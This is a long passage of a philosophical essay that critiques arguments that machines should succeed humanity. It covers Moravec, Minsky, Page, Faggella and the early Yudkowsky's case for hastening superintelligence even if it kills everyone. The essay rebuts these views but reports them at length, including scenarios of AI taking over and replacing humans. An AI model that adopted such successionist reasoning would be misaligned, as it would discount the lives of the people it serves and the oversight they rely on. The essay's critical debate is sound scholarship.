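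In space, these former humans would mix with the research divisions of bankrupt companies. Moravec called both groups "Exes" and expected the difference in their origins to blur as they traded designs. An uploaded person may well be one of us in a new body, but the brain-replacement argument, even if it is sound, doesn't apply to a bankrupt mining company's laboratory, which was never human.

Besides merging their memories, Moravec's immortals would have to replace themselves bit by bit to keep up with their competitors. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Moravec wrote that their old memories and interests would at best end up in "a dusty archive". He saw the main benefit of a mind transplant as being to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans". Rubin asked who "we" were supposed to be in this account. He compared an uploaded person to an adult who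 has only other people's word that the baby in an old photograph is him.

That comparison is less damaging than Rubin thought, because people don't mourn a baby when it grows up. But babies usually grow up among people who want the result to be good for them, whereas Moravec expected his immortals to be "shaped more by external challenges than by our own desires".

### Reconstructing the dead

Moravec thought people who died without uploading their minds might still be brought back. He told Platt that the machines could re-create human civilization, with everyone in it, by tracing atomic events backwards in time. He expected this to take very little of their resources, and thought them "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

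In The New York Review of Books, Penrose called the idea "a total misconception". Astronomers can calculate where a planet was a thousand years ago because they need to follow only a few large bodies. To recover the whole past, a computer would need a far more accurate record of the present than anyone could obtain. If somebody burned a letter in 1850, the exact motion of the smoke and the light from the fire may still depend on what the letter said, but much of that light has left the Earth, and nothing can catch up with it.

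Moravec also hoped to rebuild historical figures from surviving information about them. But many different people could have left the same letters and photographs, so nobody could check whether the rebuilt person matched the original.

The machines would also need a reason to bring us back. Rubin observed in The New Atlantis that people might bring back their ancestors out of love or curiosity, human traits that a machine may lack. A machine with curiosity but no love might be worse than one with neither, since a faithful re-creation of history would include all its suffering. Moravec expected the machines to re-create us many times over and concluded that we are almost certainly living in one of their simulations already, which would mean that they reproduce suffering too.

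A dependable promise of resurrection would make death much less bad, but Moravec could offer only a guess that unknown beings might one day attempt it, by a method that probably cannot work.

### Minsky and the work of evolution

Minsky took the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec, but his essay is mostly about saving individual people from ageing and death. A woman might replace her heart, then a hip, then the worn-out parts of her brain one by one. No "them" would take over from "us" at any point. If gradual replacement preserves her, Minsky was right about her case.

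But Minsky also used the phrase for minds built from scratch. He pointed out that new brains need not start with as little knowledge as ours do, and he asked how many mind-children we should produce and who should decide their attributes. People ask such questions about someone other than themselves. The case of the woman with the replacement brain gives no reason to think that a newly manufactured mind is one of "us".

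Minsky also complained that traditional ethics concentrates on individuals "as though they were the only things of value". He wanted it to consider larger entities too, such as the sciences and the "super-persons we call cultures". On this view, machines that continued physics or music after our deaths would preserve something valuable. But he wrote that we must "also" consider these entities, which implies that individuals still matter. Valuing a culture is no reason to stop valuing the people in it, and some parts of human culture, such as lullabies, have little point without people.

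He ended by arguing that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and so our job is to see that their work does not "end up in meaningless waste". The thought is moving, but it is a weak argument for replacing anyone. Evolution had no project for us to finish, and those creatures were trying to eat, stay alive and raise their young. Even if we owe them something, we could repay it by staying alive ourselves, since humans are as much the product of that struggle as any robot would be.

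Minsky's argument also needs the claim that humanity will come to nothing unless it turns into machines. Moravec made such a claim to Platt, saying that sooner or later humans in their present form will face something they cannot survive, such as an asteroid, an incurable disease or a change in the sun. That is a good reason to have some descendants who could live elsewhere, but it is no reason to stop caring about the humans who remain, just as a family that sends one daughter abroad in case of war still cares what happens to everyone at home.

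### How children treat their parents

Human children normally live alongside their parents for decades, and the parents die of old age or illness, as they would have without children. Moravec ignored this when he compared the robots to a new generation. He forecast that the machines would come back for the Earth, and he did not allow for humans to live out their lives first.

Machines could be our rightful heirs and still have no right to hasten our end, just as a human heir has no right to kill for an inheritance. In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to make sure of his. Nobody disputed that he was the grandson or that the will named him, but New York's highest court ruled seven years later that he could not inherit.

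Moravec also described a gentler future, "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race", in which people live on taxes from robot industries. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) suggests why this might last. It describes Earth-adapted humans as ill-equipped to explore the universe and predicts that space will belong to the machines. The machines could therefore leave Earth to humans, as grown children move out of their parents' house. If humans then dwindled over many centuries because they preferred to have few babies, the family comparison would fit rather well.

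Comparing machine successors to children would also give us a reason to care about human welfare. People expect grown children to look after their parents, and expect parents to raise children who will. Anyone who took the comparison seriously would worry a great deal about how the machines were turning out.

### Who counts as human

The family comparison has also influenced what people mean by "human extinction". In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, Gregory Paul and Earl Cox predicted in *Beyond Humanity* that a more competitive organism would crowd us out, but that this would end only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form". Some philosophers have since adopted definitions that allow for this. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for Homo sapiens and any descendants "with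 at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones. On either definition, every Homo sapiens could die without humanity going extinct.

There is a good case for a wide definition. Suppose our descendants change slowly over a million years until biologists would class them as a new species. Each generation raises the next, and nobody dies early. Under a narrow definition this is human extinction, though it is hard to see what anyone has lost. Minsky's patients would also be extinct once they had replaced every part of themselves, even though they would still exist. Moral philosophers need a word for the thing whose loss would be terrible, and if that loss means that nobody is left who can love, reason or enjoy life, the definition should not depend on species.

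Torres objects that such definitions hide a disagreement. Two people may both say we should avoid human extinction, even though one wants Homo sapiens to survive and the other is working to build the species that will replace it. They would seem to be allies, but the second person's goal might appal the first.

The table compares four ways Homo sapiens could end. The comparison is based on the assumptions that a being needs consciousness to have moral status comparable to ours, and that the conscious machines count as our descendants.

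| What happens | Does humanity survive, as Greaves and MacAskill use the word? | Does anyone die early? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses gradual brain replacement, and it works | Yes | No |
| People have no more children, and conscious machines carry on | Yes | No |
| Conscious machines kill everyone | Yes | More than eight billion people |
| Unconscious machines kill everyone | No | More than eight billion people |

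Bostrom's phrase might cover even the unconscious machines, if they count as life. But he would not have to welcome them, because his definition of an existential catastrophe also includes the permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future.

Greaves and MacAskill state their wide definition of humanity openly, and it is harmless as a technical term. But it becomes misleading when somebody uses it to reassure people who have the narrow sense in mind. Most people, if told that humanity will survive, would assume that this included their children.

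## The claim that intelligence is what gives a being its worth

Minsky also welcomed the machines because they would be cleverer than we are, a reason separate from kinship. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls a day he spent with Minsky at MIT in May 1993. Horgan asked what would be left to explore once scientists had a final theory of the mind. Minsky said that there was plenty to do, and that if humans were reaching their mental limits, they would soon build machines that could surpass them as scientists. When Horgan said that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words."

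Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. A former associate had warned him not to use Minsky's outrageous remarks unless Minsky said them three times, so perhaps readers shouldn't give the word too much weight. But Minsky went on to explain that humans were just "dressed up chimpanzees" and that the important thing was to grow, "not to remain in our own present stupid state".

He was partly right. A theorem is just as true if a machine proves it, and rejecting a proof because of who found it would be bigoted. But Horgan had not done that, and a person can admire a machine's discoveries while still wanting humans to make some.

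Moravec was also unimpressed by humans, though less insulting. He complained to Platt that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist", since people need years of unnatural training and then die. After his remark about the "same old human soap opera", he added that people had surely played out most of the interesting scenarios that human relationships allow. But a couple expecting their first child do not mind that billions of others have had children before, even if the repetition may bore a spectator.

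Two decades later, a similar accusation helped to end a friendship in Silicon Valley. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. By several accounts, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it at one of Musk's birthday parties. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had listened to the two men argue, reported the accusation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*, which is based on a 2023 New York Times report, places it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, during a three-day party in the Napa Valley. According to the Times, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Musk said that in that case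 humanity was doomed. He also accepted the label, saying he was pro-human.

Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped found. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he said, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

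That remark is much worse than the insult, and the evidence for it is weaker. The evidence comes from Musk, who wanted the jury to believe that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. None of these accounts comes from Page.

Musk's view seems to have shifted. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, according to Torres (2026) in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk did not say that, and people could send machines to the stars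 and stay on Earth themselves. But he was now judging humanity by what its machines achieve, which is closer to Page's standard than to the one Musk defended at his party.

### Three things "better" can mean

When Page said that the best would win, he can only have meant the best at winning. People who say that machines will be better than humans may have any of three things in mind:

- The machines will be more capable. They will prove harder theorems, build better factories and beat us in any contest for resources.
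- They will be morally wiser. They will judge more accurately what is right, and be readier to do it.
- They will be better off. Their lives will go better for them than ours do for us.

In human beings, intelligence, goodness and happiness often don't occur together. A man who never learned to read may be kinder and enjoy life far more than a brilliant surgeon who cheats his partners and hates his life.

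Almost all the evidence that Moravec and Minsky offered was about capability. They counted instructions per second and imagined thoughts running a million times faster than ours. Faster arithmetic is not evidence that machines will be wise, which has to be shown if they ought to be in charge because of their wisdom, as Yudkowsky hoped. It is also not evidence that machines can be happy, which has to be shown before anyone can claim that the universe would be happier with machines instead of us.

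Humans differ a good deal in intelligence, but we don't treat more intelligent people as mattering more, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone gives a being greater worth. Emergency wards treat the sickest patients first, regardless of intelligence, and killing a slow learner is murder just as killing a physicist is. In an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people, Thomas Jefferson observed that although Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding, "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". The principle is sound, though Jefferson himself violated it by enslaving hundreds of people.

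Governments have sometimes acted on the view that less intelligent people are worth less. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them because officials had judged them "feeble-minded", and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Racists, too, have usually tried to justify themselves by claiming that their victims were less intelligent. Minsky's insult is therefore odd, because he was dismissing a whole species for being stupid when Horgan had said nothing about anybody's intelligence.

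A defender of Minsky could appeal to how people value humans and animals. Most people think it is worse to kill a woman than a mouse, and if asked why, they mention things like her plans, her friendships and her understanding of her own life. These depend on intelligence, so perhaps a superintelligence has more worth than a woman for the same reason that she has more worth than a mouse.

Anyone who claims that intelligence gives a being its worth has to say whether worth rises steadily with intelligence or begins at some threshold. If it rises steadily, then clever people are worth more than dull ones, which hardly anyone will accept. If there is a threshold, such as being able to reason about one's own life and make claims on others, then ordinary adults have already crossed it, and a machine that crosses it by a wider margin has no greater worth. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in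 2009 that the moral status of persons depends on a threshold, so enhanced humans would be our moral equals however gifted they were.

We can't rule out a second threshold above us, just as a mouse can't rule out persons. But nobody has said what the extra ability would be, or why one being's having it should take away another's rights. The woman's plans do not become less important to her when someone with grander plans moves in next door. At most, a second threshold would determine whom we should save from a burning building if we could save only one.

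### Intelligence without experience

A chess program has no welfare, however many games it loses, because nothing that happens to it feels like anything. If a superintelligence also feels nothing, it could fill the galaxy with what it builds and be no better off, and replacing humanity with it would remove everyone on Earth who could enjoy the result.

In Isaacson's account, Page asked why consciousness would be any less valuable if somebody reproduced it in a machine. It probably wouldn't be. But Page was assuming that the machine would be conscious, and nobody knows whether an intelligent machine would be.

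Minsky told Horgan that consciousness was a "trivial" issue and that he had solved it. He described it as a kind of short-term memory, "a low-grade system for keeping records". Programs written in the language LISP, whose steps a user could retrace, were in his view "extremely conscious", far more so than people with their shallow memories. By that definition, a supermarket's stock-control system has plenty of consciousness, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about it. If consciousness is instead whatever makes a toothache bad, good record-keeping does not show that a machine has it.

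Moravec expected his robots of the 2030s to say things like "I don't like to bump into things", which he described as a compact way of reporting that the robot receives an internal negative signal when it collides with something. Platt writes that Moravec sidestepped the question of whether the signal hurts. Moravec asked how we can prove that a robot isn't conscious if it says it is and seems to be.

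We can't prove that a robot isn't conscious, but we can't prove that it is either. A robot's claim to have feelings is weaker evidence than a person's, because its makers may have programmed it to say so, or it may have learned to talk from people who describe their feelings. This uncertainty is a reason to treat machines gently, since mistreating them on a large scale would be dreadful if they can suffer, but it doesn't justify giving them the planet. Being kind to machines that feel nothing would only waste some kindness, whereas if we died out to make room for them, nobody would be left who could benefit.

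The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that welfare does not require consciousness. On their view, a being with beliefs and desires can be better off when it gets what it wants, whether or not it feels anything, so some AI systems may already have wellbeing. If they are right, a superintelligence without feelings could still have a good life, or a bad one if it wanted things that it could not get despite its intelligence.

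A conscious superintelligence might be unhappy too. Minsky told Horgan that if you like something very much, you should regard this as "a kind of brain cancer", because a small part of your mind has learned to switch off the rest. He had been a musical prodigy but gave up playing because he found music was becoming a soporific. He treasured the thrill of being unable to do something. A machine with his tastes would be versatile and restless, which may be admirable, but it might not have a better life than a contented amateur musician.

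### Singer and the interests of machines

The word that Page used against Musk comes from the movement to protect animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's argument is short:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
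3. A being's species does not, in itself, make its suffering matter more or less.

It is therefore wrong to discount an animal's pain merely because it is an animal, just as racists are wrong to discount the pain of people of another race.

People often justify ignoring animals' pain by saying that animals are less intelligent. Singer replied that some humans, such as infants and people with very severe brain damage, reason less well than a dog or a pig, but we would be horrified if a laboratory used them for painful experiments. If intelligence were what protected people, these humans would have no protection. If something else protects them, a pig's lack of intelligence cannot be a good reason to ignore its pain. He quoted Jefferson's remark about Newton, as well as Jeremy Bentham's argument that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

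The classic argument against speciesism is also an argument against ranking beings by intelligence. Anyone who calls humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and then stops caring what happens to them has rejected that argument, even if he uses its vocabulary.

Singer's argument does apply to machines. Richard Sutton told the Wall Street Journal, in the essay excerpted by Slashdot, that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". Singer would agree. By his argument, if a machine can suffer, its suffering counts as much as similar suffering in a person, whatever the machine is made of. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating the machines. A company might want to rewrite a machine's goals or shut it down to protect the public, which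 we would not normally do to a being that mattered morally.

But equal consideration also protects people. A woman wants to live because of her work, her friends and the summer she has planned. These reasons don't depend on her DNA, so they are just as strong even though her DNA isn't sacred. Ignoring her interests because she is not a machine would be as wrong as ignoring a machine's because it is not human.

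In the reports of the party, Musk was worried that machines would destroy humanity. A person can object to that while giving machines as much consideration as anyone else, since we also object when humans kill humans. Page's accusation of speciesism would be fair if Musk would have tortured a conscious machine for fun because it was only a machine.

Equal consideration of interests does not guarantee that human interests will prevail in every conflict. A utilitarian such as Singer adds up interests, so if machines could enjoy life far more than we can, their total welfare might outweigh ours. But that argument would rest on the machines' welfare, not their intelligence.

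### Williams and the human side

Musk could also have said that he was biased towards humans and saw nothing wrong with it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended roughly this position in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so nothing, including humans, is important or unimportant to it. We are important to ourselves, and he did not think we needed the universe's approval.

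Williams denied that favoring human beings because they are human is like racism. He thought "it's a human being" was a good enough answer to someone who asks why you pulled a stranger out of a river. Racists, he observed, have seldom thought that "he's white" was reason enough by itself. They have also claimed that people of other races were stupid or dangerous, and these claims were false.

Williams then imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know a great deal about us and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning convincing and offer to help. Williams thought the only question left to ask those humans was "Which side are you on?"

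The best objection to asking which side someone is on is that people have asked this in many wars and massacres, often to silence somebody with a conscience. Singer made a similar complaint in a reply published in 2009. People have used loyalty to their own group to excuse racism for centuries, and they have not always relied on false beliefs to do so. A slave-owner in 1860 could have admitted that the abolitionists had the better argument and still said that he knew which side he was on. If loyalty did not excuse him, it is not obvious why it should excuse us.

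People rarely need loyalty to object to their own destruction. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024) describes an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He asks whether it was racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He relies on rights to life, liberty and property, which belong to both sides. A third species related to neither side ought to favour the humans too, and nobody could accuse it of bias in favour of its own kind.

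Williams's aliens are a harder case, because he stipulates that they are fair and implies that they may be right about the consequences. If they are right, and if only consequences matter, loyalty is the only remaining reason to oppose them, and the comparison with the slave-owner becomes uncomfortable. Most people would deny that only consequences matter, and would say that fair-minded beings do not exterminate eight billion people to improve their surroundings. Alexander similarly writes that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

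Loyalty still explains why someone would grieve for humanity in particular, and why a mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but it does not allow her to steal the other child's food. It might also justify saving a person before a conscious machine when both are in danger, but not treating the machine as if it felt nothing.

### What a worthy successor would need

Some writers have tried to say which machines, if any, we could reasonably allow to replace us. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, considered this question for AI that is not trying to do what its makers want. He separated the question of whether an AI deserves moral consideration from the question of whether it would be a good successor, meaning one to which we could sensibly hand control of the future. People tend to confuse the two. A dog, for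 example, deserves moral consideration but would not be a good successor.

Christiano noted that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought they were comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists picture automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange new kind of art, but he wrote that it is equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo doing so and maximizing some strange new kind of profit. He considered both comparisons crude and concluded that a slogan couldn't settle the matter. He took seriously the idea that we might be happy to be succeeded by a mind that had evolved in a simulated world much as we evolved in ours, and that would have been willing to treat a civilization like ours generously.

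*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay that quotes Christiano, is more hopeful. It suggests that much of the pessimism comes from the stereotype of the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This seems partly right, since systems that learn from human writing are unlikely to end up with random goals. But goals that aren't random can still be narrow. PepsiCo exists to sell drinks, even though its staff have read plenty of human writing.

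Alexander would want the successors to be conscious. He would also want them to be distinct individuals, though he is unsure whether a society of copies of one AI model would resemble a nation or a hive mind. He would want them to care about art, philosophy and other things they do not need for their work. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but it would have no use for music. He would not want the successors to replace us by force.

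Alexander did not expect humans to solve the problem by merging with the machines. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could have implanted some weapons in an arm. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. Then the programs improved until the human added nothing. Alexander expected any similar period for human-AI hybrids to end before the technology for a real merger existed. He also did not expect the kind of AI he could accept to appear by default.

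Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, promotes the idea of a "Worthy Successor", which he defines as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He has stressed that it must be conscious and must keep creating new abilities and new forms of value, as life has done since it began. He uses the word "potentia" for all the powers by which living things persist and grow. Shapiro (2026), who says he used to believe something similar, summarizes Faggella's view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside.

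Faggella requires the successor to be conscious, which avoids the worst mistake, handing the universe to something that cannot enjoy it. His other criterion is again mostly about capability. Neither criterion concerns how the successor treats the people already here, so a conscious and endlessly inventive conqueror would meet both, though Alexander's condition about force would exclude it.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American policy on AI. Some guests hoped to preserve a version of humanity by enhancing it, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. Brad Carson,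 a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Faggella asked his guests to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, shouldn't we let it? The image makes the change seem harmless, because you can light one torch from another and put out the first without hurting anybody. But when a person dies, their experiences end instead of passing to a successor, and they don't benefit from a machine having its own experiences on another planet.

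Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human text, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

Samuel replies that there is no cosmic level of value. When somebody proposes to replace us with a more valuable species, she asks to whom it would be more valuable. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us." Her view is close to Williams's, and it is a good answer to Sutton's suggestion that humans might be holding the universe back, because the universe has no goals. Samuel grants that our species has always changed and will keep changing, and she thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to welcome.

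Her reply cannot show that we may ignore conscious machines, because they would be valuable to themselves as well. Some philosophers would also reject it outright. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that it would be better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if nobody could ever see either. If he was right, something can be valuable without being valuable to anyone. But Moore's argument doesn't help Faggella much, because Faggella wants to spread conscious experience through the universe, and every experience is somebody's.

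## The claim that a superintelligence would discover what truly matters

Unlike Page, Sutton and Faggella, the young Yudkowsky said he had no idea what would make the future valuable. "I ain't got a clue," he wrote of objective morality in January 1999, and added that if he had known what it was, he would not have needed superintelligences to tell him. He thought they would find out what matters, if anything does, and act on it. He concluded that people should create them quickly and accept the answer, even if it was that humans should die.

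Yudkowsky was seventeen when he first put the idea online. In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity", which gave readers an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He opened the page by imagining AIs that do the research on faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes only one, because the AIs now think twice as fast. The doublings after that take six months, then three, and infinitely many fit into four years. When someone on the list later calculated a date from this, Yudkowsky protested that it was "a metaphor, not a projection".

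### Why he expected the machines to be moral

Yudkowsky called the meaning of life "interim" because he did not know the real one. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, in December 1996, he explained what he was looking for. Someone might cross the room to get a tissue because they want to blow their nose, and want to blow their nose to stop an itch. Each goal is justified by the next, and Yudkowsky traced most such chains back to desires that evolution or upbringing had given people, and that he thought had no justification. The Meaning of Life would be a goal that justified itself, just as a First Cause would need no earlier cause. He reasoned that since it would depend on nothing else, it would not depend on who was asking, and would hold for every mind.

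The chain of justification may not have to end in some ultimate purpose. A man with an itchy nose has a good reason to reach for a tissue, and he would still have it after learning that evolution made itching unpleasant. But Yudkowsky felt that a desire needs further justification before it counts as a reason. On that view, nobody has yet found a good reason to do anything, and finding one becomes urgent.

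In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave his fullest explanation of why a superintelligence that discovered what truly matters would act on it. "Questions of morality are questions of truth," he wrote, and he argued that truths survive increases in intelligence better than lies do. Each time a self-improving AI redesigned itself, it could work out a logical goal again from the reasons for it. A goal that programmers had put in would have no such reasons behind it, so if it dropped out once, it would never come back. He gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the logical goals were certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design. He thought it was wishful thinking for people to expect their future selves to go on enjoying chocolate.

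The argument as a whole had four steps:

1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. A superintelligence would find those answers and follow them.
3. If nothing matters, it makes no difference what we do, so we can ignore that possibility when we decide.
4. We should therefore create superintelligence as soon as we can, even if it kills us.

He acknowledged that it might, writing in the same essay that humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed every month.

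In 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that the Powers would be ethical and therefore would not kill anyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he still believed they would be ethical but was no longer sure this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He was willing to accept "a painful death, for myself, for those I love" and for everyone else as his only reward. He wrote that all earlier generations had died too, and asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

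This post comes closest of all the early texts to the indifference conclusion, but Yudkowsky's indifference was conditional. In 1996 he wrote that if our lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for atoms, but that he believed our lives did have meaning. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors". Becoming our successors would not require people to die first.

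Some of Yudkowsky's confidence came from how he defined objective morality. When a list member complained in January 1999 that nobody could define it without going in a circle, he suggested "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). On that definition a superintelligence cannot choose wrongly, just as a king cannot be unjust if justice is whatever kings decree. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to agree with each other, or at least to rule out some choices. But their agreement might not show that a choice is right. They might all choose to use the atoms in human bodies simply because atoms are useful.

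### The decision in numbers

The third step, about ignoring the case in which nothing matters, is easier to judge with figures. The figures below are invented and based on the worst case for us, in which a superintelligence would kill everyone and use our atoms for something better by the true standard, if there is one.

| | Hasten superintelligence | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Some things matter, whoever is judging | 100 | 20 |
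| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 |

People who hold back get 20 in the top row because they would presumably do some good by accident. If there is a 50 percent chance that something matters, hastening is worth 50 on average and holding back is worth 10. If the chance is only 1 percent, hastening is worth 1 and holding back 0.2. Hastening is worth more at every probability above zero, which is why Yudkowsky could write in 1998 that the odds hardly affected his dedication, and that he could calmly consider the possibility that life was meaningless.

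This reasoning is good within limits. A man choosing between two restaurants can ignore the chance that both are closed, but he still needs to consider everything else that might happen, such as getting food poisoning at one of them.

Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed out that the table is missing a row. He thought it suspect to claim that the only possibilities were "objective meaning" or "no meaning at all". Perhaps some goals have value only to the person who holds them. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the AI might be right to count that as good and he might be right to count it as bad. He would then have no reason to help build it. Unlike the case in which nothing matters, this one still affects the decision whether to build the AI.

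Fabulich was thinking of what matters to each agent. The table below uses a version of this idea for humanity as a whole, in which value exists but depends on what humans care about. The numbers are again invented.

| | Probability | Hasten superintelligence | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is the same for every mind | 25% | 100 | 20 |
| Value depends on human concerns | 25% | −100 | 20 |
| Nothing matters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
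| Expected value | | 0 | 10 |

With these payoffs, holding back is now the better choice. Hastening is better only if universal value is more than one and a half times as likely as value that depends on us. The answer therefore depends on the probabilities that Yudkowsky felt free to ignore.

He could have resisted by raising the stakes in the top row. There is no settled way to compare how much is at stake under different theories of value, and if the universal kind were worth a million instead of 100, hastening would again be the better choice. But anyone can win such an argument by inventing a larger value, and a preacher's promise of infinite bliss would outweigh even the million.

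Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same morning that his account of how to program an AI's interim goals was out of date, and that his newer approach did not rely on objective morality. The AI would only have to assume that one of its options was "most correct", he wrote, and "you may add 'to the AI' if you wish". That may be a sensible way to program a machine, but it concedes Fabulich's point, because the people the AI dismantles have no reason to be pleased that it did what was most correct "to the AI".

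### The argument from survival

Yudkowsky also had a reason for haste that did not depend on any theory of value. In the March 1999 thread, he called his moral argument a supplement to a "very practical" one: without some kind of transhuman intelligence soon, "we're dead meat". He gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving. He most feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he thought would realistically come before 2015. He thought an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence would realistically arrive in 2020, while turning a human into a Power would take until about 2040, so AI was more likely to arrive in time to save people.

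Yudkowsky wrote that what the AI would then do with humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and that he just didn't know. But after allowing for what had to happen first, he thought this coinflip offered about ten times as much hope as all other happy outcomes combined. He did not publish his calculation, but he may have given a hurried project an even chance of beating the war, and the Powers an even chance of then being kind. Humanity would have a 25 percent chance of surviving by that route, and everything else would add 2.5 percent, for a total of 27.5 percent, just under his 30.

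Calling this argument indifferent to human welfare would be unfair. It resembles the reasoning of someone who tries to save a patient by rushing her into a risky operation because she will otherwise die. Yudkowsky told den Otter in March 2000 that the correct action was the same whether you were selfish, altruistic or devoted to objective morality. He would have had a strong case if his forecasts had been right.

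The predicted nanotechnological war has not happened, and as of 2026 nobody has the weapons to fight one. Without that deadline, the same kind of arithmetic gives a better result for waiting. Suppose the yearly risk of some other catastrophe is 1 percent, and twenty years of careful work would raise the chance of a kind superintelligence from 50 to 80 percent. Humanity would have an 82 percent chance of getting through the twenty years, and so about a 65 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 50 percent for going ahead at once.

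The coinflip is also doubtful. By March 2000, Yudkowsky was using 30 percent for the chance that an AI would turn out well, and when den Otter asked where the figure came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled it out of thin air. He would still defend a range of 10 to 70 percent, because anything outside it would require knowledge that nobody had. But ignorance doesn't always justify a probability near the middle. Someone who knows nothing about a safe's combination should put their chance of opening it on the first try well below 10 percent. Similarly, if most goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to take our atoms, not knowing its goals is a reason to be very worried.

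### Den Otter's refusal

Den Otter dismissed the moral argument, writing that if objective morality required him to die, "it can go and kiss my ass". He thought morality was probably subjective, but he did not much care, because he believed that trying to stay alive and prosper was always a good decision.

If objective morality exists and requires his death, den Otter was announcing that he would do wrong, which, taken literally, isn't an argument against objective morality. But he also observed that staying alive gives him time to think about philosophical questions, including whether morality requires his death. This is a better point than his tone suggests, because someone who wrongly decides to live can change their mind later.

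He could also have said that such a demand is evidence of a mistake. If a shopkeeper's accounts show that she owes more money than exists in the world, she checks them for an error. Likewise, if a chain of moral reasoning concludes that everyone you love should die, one of the steps is probably wrong.

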